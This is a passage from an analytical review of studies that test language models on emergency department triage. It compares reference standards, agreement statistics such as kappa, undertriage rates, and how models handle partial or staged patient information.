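In children, triage looks even less accurate when judged by the outcome rules. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied similar measures to more than a million visits, also in northern California. The medical news site MDedge reports that 34.1% of the children had the right level, 58.5% were overtriaged and 7.4% were undertriaged. *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, on the emergency medicine education site ALiEM, describes a study of 74,564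 visits with nearly the same split. Nurses gave level 2 to 83.5% of the behavioural health visits, and the researchers judged 57% of all visits to be overtriaged. But suicidal intent is a reason for level 2 whatever tests follow, so at least some of those nurses were following the handbook.

All this evidence predates the fifth edition, which put more weight on abnormal vital signs. Sax and colleagues call for follow-up studies of the new version, but no study appears to have measured its accuracy yet. Even *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, November 2026) analyses visits from 2011 to 2019.

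### Four reference levels and their flaws

A researcher who wants to score a model can take the reference level from four places:

| Source of the reference level | What it has going for it | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse on duty | Saw the patient, at the right moment | One hurried opinion, open to bias and to pressure from crowding |
| A physician | More training, and often more information | Often set with hindsight, and the nurse's level may sway it |
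| An expert panel | Several opinions, applied consistently | Usually judges a written summary, not a patient |
| The patient's later course | Does not depend on anyone's opinion of the level | Unknowable at triage, and partly a product of the level |

Hinson and colleagues compared nurses' triage levels with physicians' at a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The treating physician entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing by then what the patient had needed. By that standard, the nurse's level was in the wrong tier (high, moderate or low urgency) in 17% of 96,071 visits. The undertriaged patients had more admissions and more critical outcomes, which suggests that the physicians' corrections reflected real differences in acuity.

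The errors there are quite different from those in California. Hinson and colleagues' percentages work out at roughly 9% undertriage and 8% overtriage, whereas Sax and colleagues found almost nine times as much overtriage as undertriage. The studies covered different hospitals, and one used three tiers instead of five levels, but physicians may also be less likely than a computer that counts resources to classify a nurse's caution as overtriage. They may also be inclined to keep the level the nurse assigned. EMRA, an association of emergency medicine trainees, warns physicians about "triage cueing", in which the assigned level influences their own judgement of the patient.

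Estimates of undertriage in older patients depend heavily on the reference used. With Sax and colleagues' rules, people aged 80 and over had a 34% lower risk of undertriage than those aged 18 to 29. With the Brazilian physicians' levels, patients aged 70 and over had 1.5 times the odds of undertriage of young adults at level 3, and 2.2 times the odds at levels 4 and 5. Nguyen used another reference, death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. Across 418,025 stays in MIMIC-IV, the database Gaber and colleagues used to test the Claude models, patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of younger adults at the same ESI levels. A model scored against those nurses' levels is marked correct for repeating them, even though the same level carries more risk for older patients.

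Researchers have not agreed on a reference standard for urgency, though hard outcomes such as death seem the most objective choice. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients, most of which used admission to intensive care or death soon after triage as the standard. The ESI flagged 81.8% of the patients who died and 81.5% of those who went to intensive care, usually by putting them in level 1 or 2. For deaths, the results of individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. The pooled figures are much higher than the 65.9% in California, where the list of critical events was longer and included treatments that many survivors receive.

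Outcomes also depend on the triage level. Hinson and colleagues point out that the level influences which tests physicians order and whom they admit. A level-2 patient may get a heart tracing, blood tests and a scan partly because of the level, and those tests then make the level look right. A level-4 patient goes to the fast track, where nobody orders a scan, and the short list of tests makes that level look right too. If that patient goes home and dies, the emergency record may never show it, and Sax and colleagues did not follow patients after the visit. Fast treatment can also make a correct high level look too high, as with tension pneumothorax. If prompt antibiotics keep a level-2 patient out of intensive care, that patient can count as a false alarm.

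Some studies use more than one reference. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* scored its model against both a consensus of expert nurses and what happened to the patients, and calls both "pragmatic proxies" for severity. When a model does well on both, a shared flaw is less likely to explain the result.

### Inherited error

A model that reproduced the Californian nurses' levels perfectly would have 100% exact agreement and a kappa of 1, but it would also put a third of critically ill patients in levels 3 to 5 and undertriage Black patients more often than white patients. A model that satisfied Sax and colleagues' rules for every visit could agree with the nurses on at most 67.8% of visits, because it would have to differ wherever the rules mark the nurse as wrong.

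A model's accuracy can be very uncertain even when its agreement with nurses is known. Suppose each patient has one right level and nurses find it for 680 patients out of 1,000. A model agrees with the nurses on 700. At best, it matches them on all 680 correct levels and is right wherever it disagrees, so it is right for 980 patients. At worst, it repeats all 320 of their mistakes and is wrong wherever it disagrees, so it is right for only 380. Real models will fall well inside that range, but a 70% agreement score isn't enough to work out where.

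Researchers can narrow the range by looking only at the disagreements. They could show each disputed case to a panel that doesn't know which level came from the model, or compare what later happened to the patients the model rated more urgent with what happened to those the nurse rated more urgent. Some researchers have compared later outcomes and found that models did better than nurses. Others train models directly on outcomes, which avoids copying the nurses' levels, but these models still learn from treatment decisions that the levels influenced.

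### What the nurse saw and never wrote down

Human levels have one advantage over any record, because a nurse saw the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses that a patient's appearance, effort of breathing, pulses and skin may be enough to recognise someone who needs a lifesaving intervention, and that they should not delay care to take a full set of vital signs. The sickest patients may therefore have the least detailed triage notes. Proehl likewise describes triage as using knowledge and experience to pick out the cues that matter, and a nurse under pressure won't type all of them.

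When a model reads "62-year-old, short of breath" and assigns level 3, but the nurse assigned level 1, the nurse may have seen that the patient's lips were blue. On this view, some of the errors that models appear to correct are cases where the nurse had better information, and a nurse's level is useful as a reference partly because it preserves that information as a number.

The argument has merit, especially where a nurse rated a patient as more urgent than the notes suggest, but it does not show that the levels are reliable in general. The Californian nurses also saw their patients, yet they assigned a third of the critically ill to level 3 or below. Nurses' unwritten impressions can also reflect prejudice, which is one possible reason Black patients were undertriaged more often after adjustment for vital signs.

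An expert at the bedside can see what the triage nurse sees and still judge the patient independently. A Hong Kong study, *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, had a triage nurse, a study nurse and an adjudicator assess each patient independently at the same moment, with the adjudicator's level as the reference. The method is expensive, and the study covered only 151 patients on a three-level scale. The scale identified 68.2% of the patients who needed earlier attention, but there were so few of these patients that the confidence interval ran from 45.1% to 86.1%.

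## How closely do language models match the levels given to real patients?

An early test on real emergency records used an easier task than triage. In 2024, Christopher Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, gave GPT-4 the histories of two past patients at a time and asked which one was more urgent. Solomon (2024) reported the study for HealthDay in *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage*. GPT-4 was right on 89% of 10,000 pairs, and an earlier model on 84%. On a subsample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 scored 88% and a physician 86%. The two patients always had different ESI levels, and the researchers used all ten combinations of levels equally often, so 60% of the pairs were at least two levels apart. In random pairs from the northern Californian mix of patients, about 45% would share a level, and 83% of the rest would be only one level apart.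 The histories also came from physicians' notes, which usually contain more information than a triage nurse has.

### Two large tests on ordinary arrivals

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested whether models could assign a level to one patient at a time. Between June 2024 and July 2025, 25 emergency physicians at a university hospital in Thessaloniki triaged 39,375 patients of all ages with the ESI. The physicians train on the scale every year and consulted a senior colleague when unsure. Seven models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus the vital signs and level of consciousness if the physician had recorded them. Vital signs were missing mainly for patients with clearly minor problems. In response to one fixed prompt, each model gave an ESI level, one of 15 destinations in the hospital, and a decision on whether to admit the patient. The prompt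 included an instruction to apply the ESI algorithm carefully, but not the algorithm's steps.

| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average error in levels (negative means too urgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
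| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

The highest of these kappas is far below the 0.79 that the pooled studies found between human raters. In the paper's abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 ties for the top score, but in the results it is third, behind Gemini 2.5.

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek's rate of agreement with the physicians was 16 percentage points higher. Quadratic weighting can produce similar kappas when one model makes more errors but smaller ones. DeepSeek matched the physicians on about 54% of all 39,375 patients if those for whom it gave no usable answer are counted as mismatches.

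All seven models overtriaged on average. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average error but the lowest kappa, which is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If all its errors had been one level, it would have rated about 37% of patients too urgent and 22% not urgent enough. The study doesn't report an undertriage rate for any model.

The models had particular trouble with the two destinations that depend on severity, the shock room (for the sickest patients) and the fast track. The study scored each destination with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the patients who belong there and sends few others there. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing destinations, scored 0.87 for eye problems and 0.85 for children, but 0.19 for the shock room and 0.24 for the fast track. It sent many patients who belonged in those two places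 to internal medicine.

In predicting admissions, the models erred in opposite directions. Qwen and DeepSeek wrongly predicted an admission three to five times as often as they missed one. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients physicians admitted. A hospital that switched models could go from too many admissions to too few, even if the two models had similar triage scores.

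Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, tested models on the cases of 16,107 consecutive adults who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Specialised nurses had recorded each patient's complaint category, vital signs and other notes in a structured system, and the ESI levels they assigned served as the reference. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.747. The top score came from a prompt that led the model through the triage decision in steps, and no other approach exceeded 0.6. Benning and colleagues conclude that such prompting seems to matter more than a model's architecture or size.

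The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.099 for the best model to 0.355 for the worst, and most models were overconfident. When the researchers reran cases, the output varied substantially in 23% of them. The models were also poor at deciding whether a patient needed the emergency department or an urgent care practice, with kappas no higher than 0.30.

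### Why the steps could matter more than the model

The ESI is a step-by-step procedure, and a model with extensive medical knowledge may still not follow it. An LLM generates text in small pieces, computing each one from the prompt and what it has already written. A prompt that asks only for the ESI level therefore requires the model to combine danger, resources and vital signs at once, whereas a prompt that asks for an answer at each decision point lets the model use each answer to work out the next.

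For the invented woman with belly pain and a heart rate of 124, a model that has to answer with one number may give weight to her being alert, walking and in moderate pain, and choose level 3. Nothing in the prompt makes it compare her heart rate with a limit. With a stepwise prompt, the model first writes that she needs no lifesaving intervention, then that she has no high-risk feature, then that she will need laboratory tests and a scan, which count as two resources. At point D it has to compare 124 with the adult limit of 100 and decide whether to raise her to level 2. If it still leaves her at level 3, staff can see which step went wrong.

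Some models write out their reasoning before answering even when the prompt does not ask for it. In Thessaloniki, GPT-5 did better in the mode that reasons first, but its kappa was only 0.258. Open-ended reasoning may help less than prescribed steps because a model can reason about how ill someone is without counting resources.

Several of the ESI's boundaries are also conventions. Tablets do not count as a resource but an injection into a muscle does, and a model could not work that out from knowledge about disease. A larger model was probably trained on more text about the ESI, but a prompt that only names the scale does not make it retrieve the rule. The study of short written cases supports this explanation, because solved examples raised the models' triage accuracy by nine points and their diagnostic accuracy by only two.

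Working through the steps also has limits, because a wrong answer at point B carries through to the final level. A general procedure also doesn't cover a particular department's practices, such as whether it routinely takes throat cultures. If the explanation is right, a model should improve when given the rules, improve further when given examples of local practice, and gain little from size alone. The German range of 0.18 to 0.75 cannot settle this, because it reflects differences in both models and prompts.

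### Rules, past cases and local habits

In *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 on the triage scale used at their hospital in Kütahya, Turkey. The five-level scale is based on the ESI and runs from green through yellow-1, yellow-2 and red-1 to red-2, the most urgent. They gave the model the scale's definitions and decision rules, then the age, sex, complaint, known illnesses, vital signs and consciousness score of 1,960 adults, and had it reply with only a label. Its quadratic weighted kappa against the triage staff was 0.824. When the researchers repeated 500 cases, the kappa between the model's two sets of answers was 0.976.

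That result is much better than any in Thessaloniki, and the model reached it without writing out its steps. Knowing the rules may therefore matter more than working through them in writing. But Halıcı and colleagues did not test the same model without the rules, so their study cannot show how much the rules contributed to the score.

A Hong Kong study, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, made a controlled comparison of one model, DeepSeek-V3, with and without retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. For each patient, the retrieval system picks up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and finds similar patients among 3,000 past visits to the same hospital. The model then proposes one level from the formal definitions, one from the guideline sections and one from the past cases,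 and reconciles them. The whole process takes about a minute. The version without retrieval used the same table of definitions and the same reasoning structure.

Two senior nurses set the reference level for 236 patients from the original triage notes, and a third settled their disagreements. Given the definitions and a reasoning structure but no retrieval, DeepSeek-V3 matched the reference level exactly for 54.2% of patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.801. Retrieval gave it more specific guidance and raised exact agreement to 80.2%, with a kappa of 0.902. The two senior nurses had a kappa of 0.887 with each other.

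Guideline sections alone helped most with category 1, the critical patients. Past cases helped most with categories 3 and 4, which contain most patients and on which Hong Kong's nurses agree least. This fits the idea that written rules work well for identifying clear emergencies, while the line between "urgent" and "semi-urgent" depends more on how a hospital's nurses usually draw it.

Retrieval also narrowed the differences between models. Without it, Claude 3.7 had a kappa of 0.840, DeepSeek-V3 0.801 and GPT-4o 0.778. With it, all three scored between 0.89 and 0.90. Claude and GPT-4o had only one run each, but the pattern is consistent with Benning and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of model matters less than the instructions it is given.

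Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task, is another way to teach a model local practice. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. They trained it on summaries of about 117,000 visits to one children's hospital, each with the nurse's ESI level, and tested it on 353 well-documented visits to the same hospital. They left out children with mainly psychiatric problems and those who bypassed normal triage, which removed the level-1 patients.

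| Model | Disagreed with the nurse | Not urgent enough | Level 2 rated 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o with the ESI handbook | 48.1% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion parameters) | 52.6% | 22.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 51.7% | 20.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 25.9% | 13.4% | 6.3% |

The percentages are shares of all 353 children. A model 17 times the size of Qwen2.5-7B matched the nurses no better. Training on the hospital's own records halved the disagreement, while training on 245 practice cases from the ESI handbook helped much less. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a smaller and older language model, disagreed with the nurses on 29.3% of the children, so most of the gain came from the hospital's records and little from the newer technology.

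Retrieving passages from the handbook cut GPT-4o's disagreement by nine percentage points but raised the fine-tuned model's from 25.9% to 66.2%, mostly through overtriage. Aljohani and colleagues suggest that simple retrieval may add uncertainty to a task with fixed rules. They also gave several copies of the fine-tuned model different roles, such as following the rules strictly or watching vital signs, and had them vote on the level. The votes matched the nurses' levels less often than a single copy did. More guidance does not always help, since irrelevant passages or conflicting opinions can make a model worse.

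Physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases agreed with the nurse's level 74% of the time, the same rate as the fine-tuned model. The model may therefore match the nurses about as closely as another clinician would. It may also have learned the nurses' mistakes, because overtriage of level-3 children at that hospital routinely exceeds 25%.

### When the choice of model still matters

Two models given the same instruction performed very differently in a children's emergency department in Istanbul. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses, GPT-4o and Grok 3 on 1,505 children. Both models received the ESI criteria and a description of the hospital, then each child's age, sex, complaint and its duration, chronic illnesses and vital signs. Paediatric specialists set the reference level 15 to 30 minutes after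 arrival, without knowing the nurse's level or any test results.

| | Kappa | Exact agreement | Level-2 children recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 76.1% | 107 of 129 |
| Nurses | 0.42 | 53.1% | 48 of 129 |
| Grok 3 | 0.31 | 47.0% | 126 of 129 |

Grok 3 found nearly all the level-2 children, but almost two-thirds of the children it placed at that level belonged at a less urgent one, including 172 from level 3. Prompts and rules did not make up for the difference between these two models. In Hong Kong, the models were closer to each other to begin with and had much more material to work from.

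The nurses' kappa of 0.42 understates how well they did. The paper's full table of their answers gives a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66, which is the figure to compare with other studies. The paper reports 34.5% undertriage by nurses, but the same table gives 27.3%. The paper's overtriage count for Grok 3 also does not match the errors it describes. Because of these discrepancies, only the larger differences between the raters are reliable.

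About 88% of the nurses' disagreements with the specialists were among levels 3 to 5, where the level depends mainly on predicted resources. Doctors order the tests and treatments, so a specialist is better placed than a nurse to predict them. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the specialists more often than the nurses did partly because it better predicted what doctors would do. This explains less well its results on the 129 level-2 children, where it matched the specialists on 107 and the nurses matched them on 48. Nearly half of those children were later admitted. But Aygun and colleagues excluded children who came by ambulance or with injuries, and none of the remaining children were level 1.

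### High agreement and missed emergencies

Halıcı and colleagues' kappa of 0.824 would count as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Their full table of answers is less reassuring:

| Level from triage staff | Patients | Same level from model | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-2 (most urgent) | 50 | 54% | 46% | n/a |
| Red-1 | 410 | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Yellow-2 | 229 | 31% | 24% | 46% |
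| Yellow-1 | 532 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Green | 739 | 68% | n/a | 32% |

The model put 170 of the 460 red patients (37%) in a yellow category. Most of them went to yellow-2, one level below red-1, and quadratic weights penalize that error lightly. The kappa is still high because the model rarely confused the least urgent patients with the most urgent, and because the patients were spread over more levels than in a typical ESI department.

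The paper reports 71.3% exact agreement, but its table gives 64.6%, with 13.3% undertriage and 22.0% overtriage. It also reports more undertriage in patients aged 65 and over (18.1%) than in those under 45 (5.4%), and Halıcı and colleagues suggest that models may be less reliable for older people. Most of that gap arises because staff rated 42% of the older group urgent but only 9% of the younger one, so far more of the older patients could be undertriaged. Among patients whom staff rated urgent, the model also rated 63.5% of the older group and 58.7% of the younger one urgent.

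The result for injuries is more worrying. Undertriage was 22.0% among injured patients and 6.0% among those with heart complaints, even though staff rated a much larger share of the heart patients urgent. A likely reason is that the model received vital signs and a short complaint, while a nurse can also see a deformed limb or heavy bleeding. The model did better on infections, which often change vital signs.

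The fine-tuned small model had the same weakness as the one in Kütahya. It agreed with the nurses far more often than GPT-4o did, but it placed a level-2 child at level 3 or a less urgent level nearly three times as often (6.3% against 2.3% of all children). GPT-4o made fewer of these errors by overtriaging half of all the patients. A hospital that wanted to catch patients the nurses missed might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, but one that wanted to relieve crowding would not.

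In Hong Kong, the model's undertriage rate was nearly identical with retrieval (1.3%) and without it (1.7%), but the errors were different. The researchers grouped the triage categories into three bands: immediate (categories 1 and 2), urgent (category 3) and non-urgent (categories 4 and 5). Without retrieval, the model recognised all 46 immediate patients but undertriaged four urgent ones. With retrieval, it undertriaged no urgent patients but placed three of the 46 immediate patients in the urgent band. Overtriage was also lower with retrieval, at 12.7% compared with 28.8%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long urgent patients wait, which at this hospital averaged about 32 minutes, compared with 240 for non-urgent patients.

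The Hong Kong researchers also checked what happened to 226 of the patients. Of the 130 who had a serious course or needed substantial treatment, the retrieval system had placed 124 in the top three categories, and the original triage nurses had placed 117 there. They were about equally good at keeping the other 96 patients out of those categories. However, only 13 of the patients had a life-threatening illness.

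### A score that included the training cases

A model can also score well because its data already included the answers. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, built three models to assign levels on the French scale, FRENCH, from vital signs and recorded conversations between nurses and patients. The best one combined FlauBERT, a French language model with 137 million parameters, and a separate program that chose the level. It had 90.0% exact agreement with the consensus of three senior emergency physicians, and a weighted kappa of 0.800.

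Lansiaux and colleagues split 657 patients into 526 for training and 131 for testing. Their model got every training case right but only about half of the test cases. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new patients. The published scores seem to cover both groups, since getting all 526 training cases and half of the 131 test cases right gives the reported figure of 90.0%. The paper's safety analysis also includes all 90 high-urgency patients from the full set of 657.

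On new patients, the model would have done no better than a rule that always chose the most common level, which 54% of patients had. Lansiaux and colleagues acknowledge the overfitting and say that it rules out clinical use for now. The study included fewer than 1% of the hospital's visits, because only a few volunteer nurses recorded their interviews. Only four of the patients were at level 1. The reported sensitivity of 87.8% for the two most urgent levels therefore gives almost no information about how well the model would triage the sickest patients.

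The nurses in this study had a kappa of only 0.08 with the physicians, whereas published values for human raters on the ESI start at about 0.46. Lansiaux and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difference between quick decisions at the desk and later review by senior doctors. The gap is large enough that it could also come from a problem with the reference levels or the matching of records, so the comparison is poor evidence that AI beats nurses.

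### Comparing the studies

The table gives the best result from each study. The undertriage column shows the share of all patients whom that model rated less urgent than the reference level, where the study's abstract or tables provide enough data.

| Patients and setting | Reference level | Information given to the model | Best weighted kappa | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39,375 of all ages, Thessaloniki | Emergency physician on duty | Age and symptoms, vital signs if recorded | 0.47 | – |
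| 16,107 walk-in adults, Germany | Triage nurse on duty | Complaint category, vital signs, notes | 0.75 | – |
| 1,960 adults, Kütahya | Triage staff on duty | Local rules, complaint, illnesses, vital signs | 0.82 | 13.3% |
| 1,505 children, Istanbul | Paediatric specialist who saw the child | ESI criteria, complaint, illnesses, vital signs | 0.69 (not quadratic) | 14.8% |
| 657 adults, Lille | Three senior physicians reading transcripts | Recorded conversation, vital signs | 0.80 (includes training cases) | 4.6% (includes training cases) |
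| 353 children, one children's hospital | Triage nurse on duty | Summary of the triage record | None; 74.1% exact agreement | 13.4% |
| 236 of all ages, Hong Kong | Panel of senior nurses | Triage note, guideline sections, similar past cases | 0.90 | 1.3% (three bands) |

These kappas can't be used to rank the models because the test sets and reference levels differed. The Hong Kong researchers included extra critical patients in their test set, and a wider spread of levels tends to raise kappa. The reference levels there came from careful review by senior nurses, so they probably contained fewer arbitrary errors than levels assigned in routine triage. A pilot study at the same hospital scored answers against routine triage levels and found a kappa of about 0.75 for the retrieval approach and about 0.50 for the plain model. The pilot used a smaller store of past cases, but its results are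 close to the German ones.

A kappa of about 0.75 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how closely a well-instructed model from this period agrees with ordinary triage levels. Models that received only the name of the scale and a list of symptoms usually did much worse. The most convincing evidence comes from comparing models with and without local material, since the patients and the reference stayed the same. These comparisons also had the smallest samples, with 236 and 353 patients, each from a single hospital.

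High agreement in one hospital also may not carry over to another. The Hong Kong system drew its examples from the hospital that supplied the test patients, and the fine-tuned model was trained on triage levels from the same nurses who set its reference levels. In a new department, each would need that department's records to match local practice, and would then reproduce the flaws in the triage levels recorded there. None of the studies tested a system by moving it to a different hospital.

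### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those tested in these studies. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4, the Istanbul study used GPT-4o and Grok 3, the Hong Kong system used DeepSeek-V3, and the Thessaloniki group used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. The most recent model tested was ChatGPT 5.2, in the Kütahya study, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models. No published study appears to have compared the triage levels assigned by the leading models of late 2026 with those given to real emergency patients.

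The nearest substitute is Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark that scores how safely models handle 900 written cases. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of 20 models with 73.5 points, but it was statistically indistinguishable from the next four (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). GPT-5.2 ranked ninth with 60.9. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored −116.6, worse than a rule that treats every patient as an emergency.

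The reference answers in this benchmark also came from AI models, including some of those it ranks, so a model may gain points by resembling the models that wrote them. Clinicians are still checking the reference answers. Cortico also left out some cases that turned out to be harder. In an audit, 27.0% of the models' answers to those cases were unsafe according to the reference answers, against 14.8% for the cases it kept, so the published scores understate failures on complex patients.

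The newest models outperform GPT-5.2, which is a reason to expect some improvement in triage, but not to assume it. In Thessaloniki, both versions of GPT-5 agreed with the physicians less well than Gemini 2.5, an older model, did. The German and Hong Kong studies found larger gains from better instructions than from changing the model.

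## How do models cope when information is missing or arrives piece by piece?

Models have coped badly so far, though how badly depends partly on the test design. Most studies on real patients gave the model a finished record, for which a nurse had already chosen the questions, left out the answers that didn't matter and written down the rest. In real triage, someone has to decide what to ask next, whether the patient has failed to mention something important, and when to stop because another answer would not change the triage level. A model can score well on finished records without being able to do any of this.

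If the record of the woman with the sudden headache says that the pain peaked within seconds, level 2 is an easy answer, but the hard part was thinking to ask how quickly it peaked.

### Showing the conversation in stages

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on conversations that grew longer. They started from 425 emergency records in the MIMIC-IV database, spread almost evenly over the five ESI levels, and had an LLM write a conversation between a nurse and a patient for each. The conversations averaged 20 turns. Each model read the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and chose a level. It chose again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns. The same models also triaged the complete records, and every prompt included the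 ESI's rules. The scores are quadratic weighted kappas:

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

On average, 16 more turns of conversation did not help any model. The two Qwen models got significantly worse, and the other changes were small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on complete records but fourth on whole conversations, so a hospital could not have used the first ranking to predict the second.

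Most of the models' answers were level 2 or 3, and all six undertriaged level-1 patients at every stage. The models also agreed with one another (average kappa about 0.72) much more than with the reference levels. Combining their answers by vote would therefore mostly repeat their shared mistakes.

Srirag and colleagues tried three alternatives to the plain prompt: switching on the model's built-in reasoning, having it extract the clinical facts before working through the ESI, and taking the most common of five answers. Some of these helped at early stages, but once the conversation was complete, the plain prompt scored highest for all six models. In the German study, by contrast, a stepwise prompt did best. Wording may partly explain the difference, because Srirag's stepwise prompt ended with an instruction to pick the most urgent level that fitted. The rules in every prompt were also stricter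 than the handbook's, moving any level-3 patient with a vital sign outside the limits to level 2, whereas the handbook only calls for reconsidering the level. But the models had the same rules when they read the complete records, so the rules alone cannot explain the drop.

### Noticing a fact without using it

Srirag and colleagues deleted parts of the conversations to find out which turns mattered. Removing a block of later turns barely changed the scores, but removing the first four turns lowered kappa by up to 0.21 at the first stage. They conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning that they form a view from it and then hardly change it. The evidence for this is weaker by the end of the conversation, when removing the opening lowered kappa by at most 0.09 and the drop was significant for only three of the six models. The models could often work out the complaint from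 later turns, which may be why removing the opening had less effect by then.

There is better evidence that the models detected later facts but did not use them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each listed the warning signs in the later turns, and their lists shared an average of 3.8 signs per conversation for level-1 patients and 1.8 for level-5 patients. But in the four open-weight models, whose probabilities the researchers could read directly, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. By the end it was typically between a sixth and a half of its value after four turns. In a smaller set of conversations written by clinicians, it fell in three of the four models and rose in the other.

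*DoC* (2026) gives an example of the same behaviour in diagnosis, using a model that listens to ambulance crews and either commits to a diagnosis or waits. In one case, a 32-year-old woman had the worst headache of her life. The model waited at first, then settled on "head injury" when she said how much her head hurt. It kept that answer for roughly the next 50 utterances, while the crew reported a pulse of 118 and weakness on her left side, which suggests a stroke or bleeding in the brain.

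Srirag and colleagues also let the models choose, at each stage, whether to commit to a level or see more of the conversation. Most committed after a quarter or half of the remaining turns. Two doctors and a nurse did the same task on 50 of the conversations and tended to wait longer. The clinicians' kappas with the reference levels were between 0.887 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, and the two smallest models scored about 0.01.

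The three clinicians had between three months and two years of emergency experience and an ESI guide on the screen. They were not unusually expert, but their agreement was higher than the 0.79 in the pooled studies of human raters. Some of the difference arises because the sample had equal numbers of patients at each level, which raises kappa. Urgency may also have been easier to recognize in the generated patients than in real ones.

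### Choosing what to ask

In that study, the nurse's questions were already written, but in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ELICITED, the model had to ask the questions itself. For each of 4,041 visits in MIMIC-IV, the benchmark split the information recorded at arrival between two models. One played the nurse and was given the patient's age, sex, first vital signs and earlier diagnoses. The other played the patient and was given the complaint, pain score, home medicines, medical history and means of arrival. A persona set how talkative the patient was and how confidently they remembered things, but did not change the facts. A verifier traced every disclosed fact back to the record, and neither model could see the ESI level or anything that happened after triage.

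Eleven models interviewed the same simulated patients for up to ten rounds. After two rounds they had uncovered about 19% of the patient facts, and after six about 53%, with almost no difference between models. Differences appeared once the obvious questions had run out, and by the tenth round the weakest models had found 58% of the facts and the best 68%. Models that mixed specific questions with open-ended ones tended to find more.

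GLM-4.7-Flash uncovered the most facts by asking questions, but it had the lowest quadratic weighted kappa, 0.05, when all eleven models chose a level from the same set of finished conversations. Claude Fable 5 had the highest, 0.517, and still undertriaged 41% of the patients. Nearly half of the patients in the full set were at level 1 or 2, so the models had more chances to undertriage than they would in an ordinary department.

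Zhu and colleagues did not test the models on the complete records, so these results do not show how much accuracy a model loses by having to ask for information. The closest measure is the 59% accuracy that the simple statistical model reached after ten rounds. By then, the conversations had covered 66% of the patients' facts and 86% of the facts the researchers considered important for triage.

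The simulated patient can also reveal only what the hospital recorded. MIMIC-IV's emergency data has fields for the complaint, pain score and medicines, but none for how suddenly a pain began. A model that asked the woman with the headache whether it had peaked within seconds would usually get no credit, even though that is the most useful question in the interview.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a framework for evaluating triage tools that patients use themselves, deals with part of this problem. Its 40 vignettes also come from MIMIC-IV, but only from cases with a written history of more than 80 words, to ensure enough detail about the symptoms. It left out patients who needed treatment too urgently for ordinary triage, such as those receiving CPR, so it can't show how a tool would handle them.

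### Real conversations from Korea

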